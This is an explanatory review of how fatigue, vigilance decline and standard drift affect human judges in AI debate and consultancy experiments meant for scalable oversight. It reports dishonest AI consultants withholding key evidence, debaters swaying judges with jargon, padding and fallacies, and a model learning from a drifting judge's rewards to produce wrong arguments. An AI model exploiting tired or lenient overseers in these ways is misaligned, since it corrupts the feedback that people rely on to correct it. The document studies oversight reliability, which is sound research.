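# Fatigue, vigilance decline and drift in people who judge AI arguments over long sessions

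## What do fatigue, vigilance decline and drift mean for someone judging AI arguments?

Several proposals for supervising AI systems rely on a human judge who decides which AI answer or argument is right, usually without being able to check it fully. Experiments on these proposals need hundreds or thousands of judgements, so the same people may work for hours at a stretch or return to the task over many weeks. In that time they may improve with practice, get worse as they tire, or start applying a different standard without noticing.

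*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a large experiment that is a fair example of the work of judging AI arguments. The judge sees a web page with a question about a science-fiction story she has not read and two possible answers. Below the question is a transcript in which two copies of a language model, both with access to the full story, argue for opposite answers over three rounds and at most 900 words. Quotations appear in green if they match the story and in yellow if they do not. She splits her confidence between the answers in steps of 5% (95% at most, and never an even split), types out her reasons and submits. She then moves on to the next case, and nobody tells her whether she was right.

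The 21 judges earned $35 an hour, and each had four weeks to judge 47 such cases in the main test. In some cases they could question the AI between rounds, which meant waiting 30 to 60 seconds for a reply. The whole project took over a thousand hours and produced 6,476 judgements, or a little over nine minutes per judgement. At that rate, 47 cases take about seven hours, so a judge who left them all to the end would have a full day of work.

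### Debate and consultancy

Researchers run such studies because people will have to supervise systems that know more than they do, a problem known as scalable oversight. Developers already train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or rank a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict those judgments, and the developer trains the AI to score well with the reward model. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training teaches the AI only to sound truthful. The unread story simulates that gap in knowledge, because the advocates know the text and the judge does not, while the experimenters have the answer key.

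In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two advocates argue for opposing answers before a judge. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater facing an equally capable opponent should do best by avoiding claims the opponent can expose.

How a tired judge can save effort depends on the debate procedure. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds, so a tired judge could only skim the transcript. Michael and colleagues let judges choose when to stop and scored them by log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she asked for another round. A judge who ended on 80% after two extra rounds scored about −0.42, and one who reached 80% a round sooner scored 0.05 more. The penalty is meant to make judges stop once another round would add little, but a judge can also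 end the debate because she is tired.

In consultancy, a single advocate, who may be arguing for the wrong answer, tries to convince the judge. Michael and colleagues made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time and designed the procedure as a worst case of RLHF. A person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026), except that a deployed model usually argues for the answer it thinks correct. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied this variant, called open consultancy, in *Confirmation bias* (2025), with a model that was right on 75% of the questions in their first experiment. In this setup, the judge knows that wrong answers are the minority.

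### Four ways a judge can change

A session is a stretch of judging work that ends with a long rest, such as a night's sleep. Time on task is the number of minutes worked since the last real break.

Fatigue is a temporary state, caused by work and relieved by rest, that makes tasks feel harder or performance worse. These two effects don't always occur together. *A Proposal for a Unifying Set of Definitions of Fatigue* (Skau, Sundberg and Kuhn, 2021) uses "fatigability" for a measured decline over a period of work and "sensation of fatigue" for the felt need to rest or the feeling that effort and results no longer match. *Exploring associations of perceived mental fatigue and perceived energy with gait characteristics* reports a recent experiment in which people felt more tired after a 40-minute memory task although their reactions had become faster. A judge who says she is exhausted may therefore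 still be judging well.

A short break may not clear fatigue. *Persistence of Mental Fatigue on Motor Control* describes a study in which people did sums for half an hour. Thirty minutes of complete rest did not undo the effects, and 60 minutes only partly undid them. A later study in the same review found that people still felt tired up to an hour after some tasks, but showed no loss of alertness after half an hour.

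A vigilance decrement means that people detect fewer rare or subtle targets the longer they work at a task. The classic demonstration is the Mackworth clock task, in which people watched a moving clock hand for occasional irregularities and caught fewer of them as time passed. For someone judging AI arguments, the target might be one misleading quotation in an otherwise sound argument.

Drift is a change over time in the standard a judge applies, whether or not the judge is tired. The word comes from research on exam marking. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) describes markers whose severity changes, often gradually, when they grade many candidates over several hours or days. Learning is a gain in skill that remains after rest.

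These changes look different in the data, as an invented example shows. A consultancy judge sees 100 wrong arguments and 100 right ones when she starts, and again in each of four later conditions.

| Condition | Wrong arguments rejected | Right arguments rejected | Accuracy | Minutes per case | Standard for rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84 | 16 | 84% | 9 | – |
| After learning | 92 | 8 | 92% | 7 | unchanged |
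| Fatigue | 76 | 24 | 76% | 9 on average, very uneven | unchanged |
| Vigilance decrement | 69 | 31 | 69% | 9 | unchanged |
| Drift towards leniency | 69 | 7 | 81% | 9 | more evidence needed |

Real cases are less clear-cut than these rows. Fatigue may cause a vigilance decrement or a change of standard, and a tired judge may rush instead of slowing down.

Several changes can also happen at once. If practice adds eight points to this judge's accuracy while tiredness takes eight away, she scores 84% in both the first and fourth hours, and her accuracy looks flat over time. Someone planning the work from those scores alone would miss both effects. The judge should do better than 84% after a night's sleep, and might do a good deal worse in a longer session.

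Steinborn, Flehmig and colleagues (2010) observed something close to this in *Differential effects of prolonged work on performance measures in self-paced speed tests*. They had 100 people do simple additions and comparisons for about 50 minutes, then repeat the session a week later. In the first session, the error rate stayed between 2.4% and 2.5% in all four quarters. The average response time fell from 1,399 to 1,195 milliseconds, a sign of practice, but response times also became more uneven, which the researchers read as a sign of fatigue. In the second session, when people had already made most of the easy gains, errors rose from 1.4% to 1.9%. People also sped up a little in that session, so haste may account for part of the rise. Sums that take a second are very different from arguments that take nine minutes, so we can learn little about judges from the sizes of these effects. But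 the participants improved a great deal between sessions even though they got no feedback on their answers. Khan and colleagues withheld feedback after the initial training to limit learning, and this result suggests that doing so may reduce learning without stopping it.

### Separating ability from standard

Accuracy can also hide a change in the kind of errors a judge makes, as the last row of the table shows. The judge who drifted towards leniency loses only three points of accuracy, yet she accepts 31 wrong arguments where she used to accept 16. She is still as able to tell right arguments from wrong ones, and she now rejects fewer right ones.

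Signal detection theory is the usual tool for separating a judge's ability from the standard she applies. Psychologists first applied it to perception, for instance to listeners who had to say whether a tone was present. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists jury decisions, medical diagnosis and factory inspection among its later uses. When someone judges AI arguments, each argument makes her suspicious to some degree. Wrong arguments arouse more suspicion on average, but the two ranges overlap because some wrong arguments are smooth and some right ones are clumsy. The judge rejects an argument when her suspicion passes a certain level.

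The target is a wrong argument. Rejecting it is a hit, and accepting it is a miss. Rejecting a right argument is a false alarm. (Accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong also goes by the name of over-reliance, so every miss in a consultancy is a case of it.) Two numbers then describe the judge:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area under the curve lies to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and by symmetry z(16%) is about −1.

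Sensitivity, d′, is how well the judge tells wrong arguments from right ones, regardless of how readily she objects. At zero she cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is how much evidence she needs before rejecting an argument. A higher value means fewer rejections, and zero means she favors neither accepting nor rejecting. For the judge at the start of the table, with 84% hits and 16% false alarms, d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2 and c is −½ × (1 − 1) = 0.

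Stanislaw and Todorov work through a case with 93% hits and 31% false alarms. The d′ is again 2, but c is −0.5, which means the same ability with a greater readiness to reject. The lenient judge in the table has the opposite bias, with a d′ of about 2 and a c of about +0.5. The judge with the vigilance decrement has a d′ of about 1 and a c of 0. Both of these judges catch 69 wrong arguments in 100, so counting only the catches would not distinguish a lenient bias from a reduced ability to tell right arguments from wrong ones.

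According to Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, research on vigilance has often failed to separate two causes of falling detection, lower sensitivity and a stricter demand for evidence. False alarms tell the two apart because they rise when sensitivity falls and drop when the person becomes more reluctant to respond. The test fails if there are almost no false alarms at the start, since they then have no room to drop. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Stanislaw and Todorov cite evidence that instructions about reasonable doubt change how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell the guilty from the innocent. New instructions might likewise bring a lenient judge back to her old standard, but they would do little for one who has stopped noticing bad quotations.

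The formulas need some care with real judges. Someone who sees six wrong arguments in an hour and rejects all six has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of perception, handles such cases by adding 0.5 to the count concerned. The theory also assumes that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong arguments. Graded answers, such as probabilities, make it possible to check the widths. In a debate, leniency has no clear meaning, because one of the two arguments is always wrong and the judge must pick a side. A criterion can still measure a bias towards, for example, the answer that comes first on the page.

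Counting hits and false alarms also requires known answers, which experimenters have but real supervisors mostly lack. One solution is to mix planted items, which are unmarked cases with known answers, into the work to check the judge. An anchor item is a case shown to the same judge again later, or to several judges at different times, to detect a change in standard.

### What is at stake

How well an oversight method appears to work can depend on when the judging took place. Michael and colleagues collected judgements from February to August 2023 but only developed their consultancy procedure in June, when some judges had already been judging debates for months. Practice should, if anything, have helped consultancy, so it is unlikely to explain debate's lead of 84% to 74%. If debate had been introduced later instead, practice alone could have produced part of such a lead. Tiredness may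 have hurt consultancy, since consultancies ran longer. Khan and colleagues varied which questions each judge saw under which procedure and shuffled their order. That makes the comparison between procedures fairly safe from these effects, but the accuracy figures still average over fresh and tired work. In the newest large study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), each participant judged a single debate. This avoids carry-over between cases but doesn't show how well the same people would judge after dozens of debates.

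Fatigue and drift can also lower the quality of the labels used to train AI. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate as a way for weaker judges to produce the reward signal for a stronger model, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) observes that current oversight methods assume a single person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out over many labels, but a shift in a judge's standard does not, because it biases the labels in one direction. If the lenient judge's decisions were used as rewards, nearly twice as many wrong arguments would be rewarded as at the start of her work, and a model in training could learn to produce more of the wrong arguments she accepts.

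## Has decline been measured in people who judge AI arguments?

Apparently, no one has measured decline in people who judge AI arguments. A search of recent preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 that reports how their accuracy or time per case changes over a session, though one may exist. The two large experiments of 2023 and 2024 had other aims, but they recorded some of the judges' failures, including missed arguments and debates that ended too soon. Those records are the closest thing to direct evidence.

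### Lapses of attention

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates from its debate team, and collected 413 debates and consultancies. Humans played the advocates in 250 of these, and GPT-4 played them in the rest. The researchers tagged each human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict with one or more likely causes. They tagged the judge as inattentive, meaning the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, in 38% of these debates and 20% of these consultancies.

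Khan and colleagues did the same with the 161 wrong verdicts in their main test, where all the advocates were AI models. They found inattentiveness in 25% of the wrong verdicts from debates and 11% of those from consultancies.

In both studies debate looks about twice as bad for attention, mostly because the percentages are shares of wrong judgments and consultancy has another common source of error. A dishonest consultant can keep key evidence from the judge, which happened in 52% of the consultancies judged wrongly in the earlier study and 74% in the later one, so inattentiveness makes up a smaller share of the errors. Multiplying each share by the error rate for its format changes the comparison.

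| Study and procedure | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong verdicts tagged as inattentive | Inattentive and wrong, out of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, debate | 16% | 38% | about 6% |
| Michael and colleagues, consultancy | 26% | 20% | about 5% |
| Khan and colleagues, debate | 12% | 25% | about 3% |
| Khan and colleagues, consultancy | 22% | 11% | about 2% |

Lapses in attention therefore led to wrong verdicts about equally often in debate and consultancy. The earlier study's percentages also rest on few cases. They fit 24 wrong debates and 25 wrong consultancies, so nine of the debates and five of the consultancies involved inattention.

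The true rate of lapses is probably higher, because the researchers only tagged wrong verdicts. A judge who misses the decisive argument and guesses between two answers will be right about half the time, and the researchers would have missed those lapses. The judges in the later study were also a careful group, because Khan and colleagues kept only 21 of their original 30 judges, dropping those who agreed least with the others or wrote poor explanations. Even so, in 3% to 4% of the wrong verdicts, the judge's written reasons supported one answer but the judge had accidentally entered the other.

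One transcript from Michael and colleagues contains a lapse that the tags would have missed. The question was why a Russian spy in a story had sold small arms to some Cubans. Debater A's opening quotation mentioned "a cache of small arms", but the judge complained that A had not mentioned arms at all and put 70% on B's answer. The debate format gave A a reason to point out the mistake, and A did. On the next turn the judge apologised, writing "not sure where I was mentally last week", and moved to 60% for A. The debate ended with 99% on A's answer, which was correct.

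The apology also shows why the tags provide so little evidence about fatigue. The judge may have been tired, distracted or careless, and about a week had passed between turns. No tag in either study records how long the judge had been working when a lapse occurred.

Random lapses should do less damage when several people judge the same question. Khan and colleagues pooled up to six verdicts per question, giving more weight to confident ones, and accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. But each judge had read a newly generated transcript, so pooling also evened out differences in how well the AI debaters argued. The researchers did not establish which of the two effects explained the gain.

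### Shortened deliberation

Some judges who could choose when to stop did so too soon. Michael and colleagues tagged six of the wrongly judged debates (25%) and two of the wrongly judged consultancies (8%) as closed too early, after a single round. In two other wrongly judged debates, the judge changed her mind and closed the case at once, before either side could answer her new reasoning.

The researchers' scoring rule, log₂(p) − 0.05t, should have discouraged judges from stopping early. They set the penalty for another round at 0.05 so that a judge at 90% would gain from continuing even if her confidence rose by only two points. When judges still stopped early, the researchers suggested that the rule had not accounted for the time and effort of judging another round. Money is unlikely to explain the early stopping, since judges earned an hourly wage whatever their score.

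An example shows how an uncounted cost of this kind could change a decision. A judge is 90% sure of one answer. She expects that another round would either strengthen her view to 97% or weaken it to 60%. The chances of these must be about 0.81 and 0.19, because they have to average out at the 90% she believes now. (If she expected to end up higher on average, she ought to be more confident already.)

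If she stops now, the score she expects, leaving out the charge for rounds, is

0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) ≈ −0.469.

The same calculation gives an expected score of −0.194 for a judge who ends on 97% and −0.971 for one who ends on 60%. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is about −0.341. Another round therefore raises her expected score by about 0.128 bits. One bit is the difference in score between ending on 50% and being certain of the correct answer.

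She should go on if that gain is larger than the official charge plus whatever the effort costs her:

0.128 > 0.05 + effort cost

The effort figures here are illustrative, as nobody has measured them. If the effort of another round feels like 0.03 to her, the total is 0.08 and she continues. If it feels like 0.10, the total is 0.15 and she stops. She switches at about 0.078. Fatigue makes effort feel greater, so over an afternoon a judge could go from the lower figure to the higher one and begin closing cases she would have pursued after lunch, even if her ability to weigh arguments hasn't changed.

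Measuring accuracy would not reveal this change. Another round would leave her either 97% or 60% confident in the same answer, so she is right 90% of the time whether or not she continues. But by stopping, she doesn't find out which of her verdicts are doubtful. Had she continued, about four-fifths of such cases would have ended at 97%, with 3% of them wrong, and the rest at 60%, with 40% wrong. A supervisor could then have sent the doubtful cases to someone else, but without the extra round they can't be told apart from the others. Confidence is a useful filter. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence from the debates that judges read as finished transcripts, they kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on these was 94%.

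But effort is only one explanation for early stopping, and Michael and colleagues could not isolate it. Their judges were overconfident when they reported more than 90% confidence, and a judge who is mistakenly 97% confident sees little to gain from another round. Judges may also have stopped to avoid delay, since continuing could mean waiting days for the human debaters to reply.

Judges sometimes continued for too long. Human consultancies ran for an average of 4.0 rounds, against 2.7 for human debates, and their average score was −1.24. A judge who answered 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1. Under the scoring rule, then, many consultancy judges lost points on rounds from which they learned almost nothing. If tiredness had cut those sessions short, their scores might have improved.

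Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three, partly to keep judges from ending debates too early. This also removed the most visible sign that a judge is saving effort. In the interactive version, a tired judge could still ask the debaters fewer or lazier questions, but that might not have shown up in the results, because judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions.

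### What the 2023 and 2024 designs can show

The judges in the 2023 study averaged about 22 verdicts each over seven months, or less than one a week, so few of them can have judged for hours on end. The same people also read the stories and argued as debaters, and the researchers set aside particular times each week for this work. A judge might therefore have come to a case tired from debating, but a count of her earlier verdicts that day would not show it.

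Michael and colleagues also told judges the correct answer after every case and later held regular meetings to discuss what had gone wrong. These are close to the best possible conditions for learning, and the resulting improvement would tend to hide any decline. Some judges also joined or left between spring and summer, and skill varied widely. The two best judges got all 36 of their human debates right. A change in overall accuracy could therefore come from the turnover, even if no individual judge got better or worse.

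To check that debate's lead over consultancy did not come from a different mix of judges, the researchers fitted this model:

probability correct = σ(β₀ + β for the procedure + u for the judge + u for the judge in that procedure)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Each u term allows for a judge being better or worse than average, either overall or under one procedure. The fitted total is 1.8 for human debate, which corresponds to 86% accuracy, and 1.8 − 0.7 = 1.1 for human consultancy, or 75%. The model has no term for time on task, the number of cases already judged or the date. This omission matters more than usual because consultancy started months after debate. The difference between human debate and human consultancy has a p-value of 0.0487, just under the customary threshold of 0.05, so even a modest effect of time could raise it above that threshold.

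The 2024 study is better suited to checking for decline. Khan and colleagues collected 3,315 judgements in eight successive experiments that began between 9 November and 20 December 2023. Each judge received the questions within an experiment in random order, so hard questions should be as common late in a judge's sequence as early in it. If accuracy fell along the sequence, the questions would be an unlikely cause.

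A comparison between the eight experiments is much less informative. Accuracy for debates read as finished transcripts stayed between 86% and 92% throughout, but nearly everything else changed between experiments, including the questions, the prompts, the length of the arguments and the model doing the arguing. Better debaters might have made up for worse judging, or the reverse, so the steady accuracy does not rule out learning or drift over those weeks.

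The workload was also moderate on average. The first seven experiments came to about 112 verdicts per judge over five weeks. At nine minutes per verdict, that is a little more than three hours of judging a week. The main test required about half that pace. The published figures don't show whether judges spread the work out or did most of it in a few long sittings.

A reanalysis would need the time of each verdict and a label for each judge to reconstruct the breaks. Michael and colleagues say they publicly released their platform's code and a dataset for training models, and Khan and colleagues say they released code. A reanalyst would first have to check whether either release includes usable times.

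Even if times were available, the 2023 dataset is small enough that it could miss a substantial decline, while the 2024 dataset could reveal one. With the 154 human debates from 2023, the early and late halves of judges' sessions would have to differ by about 12 percentage points before the gap could be distinguished from chance. With the 953 verdicts in the 2024 study's main test, about five points would be enough, and with all 3,315 verdicts, between two and three. These estimates treat every verdict as independent, but the same judges and questions recur, so the real thresholds would be higher.

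Finding no decline would still be hard to interpret, because the judges chose when to work. If they stopped when they felt tired, the data would include few verdicts made while tired. To avoid this problem, the experimenter has to set the hours.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19 instead of stories. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical. Each judge said whether a claim was true, then went through three rounds with one or two AI advocates and wrote a comment after each round. The judge then answered again.

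Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while in consultancy it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The difference was largest among judges with mainstream views, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debate sessions.

A session averaged about 11 minutes, and judges completed an average of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates. At these averages, a judge who did all her debates in one sitting would have worked for a little over an hour and a half, long enough to make a decline worth looking for. The statistical models account for the judge's beliefs and experience with AI, among other things, but not for the order of her tasks.

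Every judge in this study did the consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of the 68 for the debates, favoring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more carefully chosen, which may explain some of debate's ten-point lead. Judges' accuracy before any AI argument was similar in the two phases. This shows that the debate judges did not know much more about COVID-19, but it is weak evidence of how good they had become at dealing with AI advocates.

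The researchers also removed incomplete sessions and those with abnormally short completion times. This is sensible for comparing two procedures with judges who are trying, but it discards some of the most interesting cases for studying fatigue, because we would expect judges who are tired of the work to give very quick verdicts late in a run of tasks. The team has put its data online, and the paired answers from before and after the debate would be useful in a reanalysis. If judges' first answers stayed equally good over successive tasks while the improvement after the debate shrank, the judges would seem to be getting less out of the arguments.

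The two large human studies from October 2026 avoided the problem of long sessions by keeping sessions short. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story, in a task meant to take 15 minutes. In some debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right.

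Participants could not skim, because each turn stayed on the screen for a minimum time and the verdict form opened only after the judge had marked every turn as read. The researchers also excluded 31 of the original 400 people for failing a question about the story or reading faster than 400 words a minute. The results therefore show how fresh, reasonably attentive people respond to rhetoric. They are already swayed by it, so fatigue is not needed to explain why a judge falls for padding or jargon. It is unknown whether the 8.6-point effect would grow after twenty such debates.

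In the study by Carro and colleagues, a single debate about a little-known scientific or technological development raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. They limited every turn to 100 words to hold the judges' attention, so a whole debate ran to 600 words at most. It is unclear whether brevity helps in the way they hoped. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their judges, 56% of the 16 who replied said longer arguments were easier to judge, and 38% saw no difference.

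*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) reports results by position in a session, but for a different task. Judges compared pairs of texts, one from a control condition and one from a treatment condition, and picked the one they thought a human had written. The author divided each judge's answers into early, middle and late thirds. Judges picked the control text in 45.87% of early pairs, 45.74% of middle pairs and 46.03% of late pairs, and the author concluded that fatigue had no clear effect.

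The figure barely changed, but the task left little room for change. Judges were so close to an even split from the start that guessing at random would have raised the figure by only four points. The pace was also much faster, with a quarter of the answers taking less than 10.6 seconds each, whereas a judge of AI arguments may spend ten minutes following one dispute. As with any flat curve, practice may also have offset tiredness.

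### How hard the work feels

Judges in the 2023 study agreed that human consultancies felt considerably harder than human debates, because they could never be sure whether the consultant was lying or hiding something. Of the judges who answered the survey by Khan and colleagues, 75% found debates easier to judge than consultancies and 19% found them about the same. If consultancies are also more tiring, comparing the two procedures after several hours of judging could favor debate more than comparing them when judges are fresh. Neither team asked whether the work felt harder as a session went on.

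The largest source on tiredness itself is separate from these experiments. In 2026 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, surveyed 1,488 workers about mental fatigue from overseeing AI. The answers are self-reported. They were also collected at a single point in time, so the survey cannot show whether overseeing AI tires people or whether people in already draining jobs end up with more AI to oversee. BCG sells advice on using AI, so a replication by someone without a commercial interest would be useful. The survey is a reason to take tiredness seriously in people who supervise AI, but it did not measure how many wrong arguments a tired person accepts.

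## Why does attention fail over time, and does judging arguments fit the pattern?

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators hunting German submarines missed more signals the longer they were on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his results in 1948. In his clock test, a six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face in equal jumps, one a second, and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. The person watching had to report each double jump. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives it as about 12 in half an hour. At either rate, no more than one jump in a hundred was a double jump.

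When people kept watch for up to two hours, their detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on the alertness of tank crews. Experiments with many other tasks have since produced a similar curve, with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes and the rest within 20 to 35 minutes. The curve is an average over groups, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) points out that one person's results rarely follow it closely.

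Mackworth also found that a half-hour break fully reversed the decline. In another version, people received a telephone message after an hour encouraging them to try harder, and they improved sharply without having rested. A theory of the decline has to explain both effects.

### Four explanations

According to the resource-depletion theory, close watching uses up a limited mental capacity faster than the brain can restore it. Performance should then fall more steeply on harder tasks, and only rest should stop the decline. A bonus or encouragement might lead people to use more of their capacity, which would raise their performance throughout, but the capacity would still run down. *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* (Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues, 2017) supports this theory with measurements of blood flow in the brain, which slows while people keep watch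 and slows more in tasks that demand more of memory. But blood flow might also slow because people are trying less hard, so these measurements don't prove that the capacity has run down.

According to underload theories, people's attention drifts to daydreams because the task is monotonous. A more demanding or varied task should therefore hold their attention better, whereas depletion theories predict that it would tire them sooner. Hemmerich and colleagues cite some studies in which harder tasks made the decline worse and others in which more engaging tasks improved performance. In one experiment, vigilance declined under both low and high mental load but not under a moderate load, though this result does not always replicate.

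According to the resource-control theory, a person's total capacity for attention stays the same, but her mind wanders by default, and the control that keeps it on the task weakens with time. If so, other signs of weak control, such as trouble ignoring distractions, should increase along with missed targets. Hemmerich and colleagues report one study in which the decline in control was only weakly related to the rise in missed targets, and another in which control did not decline.

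The opportunity-cost theory explains the decline as a change of priorities. People weigh the benefit of continuing against other things they could be doing or thinking about, often without being aware of it, and the task gradually comes to seem less worthwhile. This theory predicts that raising the reward should slow the decline even if nobody rests. Rewards do help, though in one study they helped only briefly. The effect of Mackworth's telephone message also fits this theory better than it fits depletion. But the call interrupted people as well as encouraging them, so it may simply have roused them.

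These theories suggest different remedies when someone judging AI arguments loses focus. If a judge's capacity for attention is depleted by the third hour, she needs rest, and paying her more for correct verdicts won't restore it. If she merely finds another round of debate less worth the effort, higher pay for accuracy or a more interesting case might be enough to restore her attention.

### Lost sensitivity or a stricter criterion?

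Researchers also disagree about what declines. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the dispute to 1963, when two teams applied signal detection theory and got opposite answers. Broadbent and Gregory found that people demanded more evidence before reporting a signal but could tell signals from non-signals as well as before. Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a real fall in sensitivity. In 1979 Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile such results. In the studies he reviewed, sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 1995 a meta-analysis by See and colleagues found falling sensitivity in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions, including many that did not fit Parasuraman's description. The average effect size was 0.71.

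Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged this conclusion in 2016, arguing that many of the apparent losses came from false-alarm rates so close to zero that they had no room to fall.

Suppose a woman looks for targets in blocks that also contain 75 harmless items, and her true d′ stays at 4. At first she reports a target when the evidence is at least three standard deviations above the average for a harmless item. She catches 84% of the targets and raises a false alarm on about one harmless item in 740. Later she grows more cautious and moves her cutoff to 3.5 standard deviations. Now she catches 69% of the targets and raises a false alarm on about one in 4,300.

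Her false alarms have become much rarer, but a block of 75 harmless items is too short to show it. She will usually have made none in either block. To avoid an infinite z, researchers often replace a rate of zero with a small figure such as 1%, for which z is about −2.3. Her measured sensitivity is then

early: d′ = 1.0 − (−2.3) = 3.3

late: d′ = 0.5 − (−2.3) = 2.8

She seems to have lost half a point of sensitivity, although she only became more cautious. The same calculation also understates the change in her criterion, giving a rise of 0.25 when the true rise is 0.5.

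Thomson and colleagues then ran an experiment with enough early false alarms for a decline to show. People watched a series of words and responded to targets, which were words that named four-legged creatures. One group saw only everyday objects among the other words, while the second group also saw lures, which named creatures without four legs and appeared as often as the targets. When the researchers counted responses to all the words, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity and become more cautious. When they compared only targets with lures, people still became more cautious but no longer seemed to lose sensitivity.

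Skinner and Giesbrecht accept the argument about false alarms and propose a different task that could avoid the problem. People watch a stream of images, most of which last 800 milliseconds, and respond to the one in ten that lasts 1,120. Detection in this task drops within about three minutes, so researchers could produce the decline several times in a session. They could also encourage people to respond more freely, which would make false alarms common enough at the start for a fall to be measurable. Skinner and Giesbrecht have not yet reported results from this version.

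Fraulini and colleagues replied to Thomson that scarce false alarms distort the criterion as well as sensitivity, as in the example above, so their scarcity is no reason to distrust only one of the two. They also objected that the word task was unsuited to the question, and noted that earlier studies had found losses in sensitivity using A′, a measure that does not assume bell curves. This last point is weaker than it looks, because Klein and Feltmate describe simulations in which A′ falls when a person's bias grows stronger, even if her true sensitivity stays the same.

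Two of these critics, Hancock and Szalma (2019), later gave the word task to 130 people in a laboratory. In *Can vigilance tasks be administered online*, they replicated the original results when they used nonparametric and corrected measures. That makes the findings on the word task more credible, but it doesn't show that they hold for other tasks.

Newer studies avoid the problem by making some targets more obvious than others and plotting how often people respond at each level. Growing caution moves the curve sideways, while lost sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses of attention lower its top end, because someone who isn't attending misses even obvious targets. McCarley and Yamani found all three changes in 2021. But *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports a larger study, in which 356 people judged the distance between two small marks 40 times a minute, a pace chosen to bring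 out any loss of sensitivity. They became more cautious and lapsed more often, but the analysis gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The researchers also reanalysed data from an earlier study and concluded that the apparent loss of sensitivity there came from a badly specified model.

The strongest recent evidence on the other side includes brain recordings from Haubert, Walsh and colleagues (2018). In *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement*, people watched for aircraft on a collision course for 40 minutes. A display appeared every two seconds, and 3.3% of displays showed a collision. Between the first and last ten minutes, d′ fell from 3.88 to 3.22 and the criterion rose from 0.22 to 0.43. In the second half, the P3b, a brain response linked to evaluating and categorizing what a person sees, became smaller and later for the rare collisions.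 It shrank most in the people whose d′ fell most, which suggests that processing itself had deteriorated. Still, a few complete lapses would also shrink the average response, and the published d′ and criterion imply false alarms on only about 2% of harmless displays.

The evidence points to caution and lapses as the more common causes, though Klein and Feltmate are right that it does not rule out a real loss of sensitivity in some tasks. The question should be easier to settle for judges of AI arguments, because they probably make enough false alarms, by rejecting correct arguments, for a drop to be visible. An experimenter could also add lures, in this case sound arguments that look suspicious, perhaps because they are clumsy or quote the story awkwardly.

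### What feedback changes

*Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) used feedback to test the depletion theory. Students saw a character flash for 40 milliseconds about once a second and pressed a key if it was a 0, but not if it was a D or a backward D. Each block had 90 trials, 15 with a 0, and ended with a ten-second pause. During the pause, some students saw an accuracy score and the rest saw only a countdown. If a mental resource was running out, the score might improve performance overall, but both groups should still decline at the same rate. If attention was drifting elsewhere, the score might slow the decline.

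The main test of this had 99 students work through ten blocks in 18 minutes. Sensitivity fell less with feedback (d_z = −0.40) than without it (d_z = −1.09). Here d_z is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes, so the average drop without feedback was slightly larger than the typical spread in people's changes. Students who received feedback also became less cautious over time than those who did not. An earlier nine-minute version with 595 students gave a similar result, with a d_z of −0.60 without feedback and almost no decline with it.

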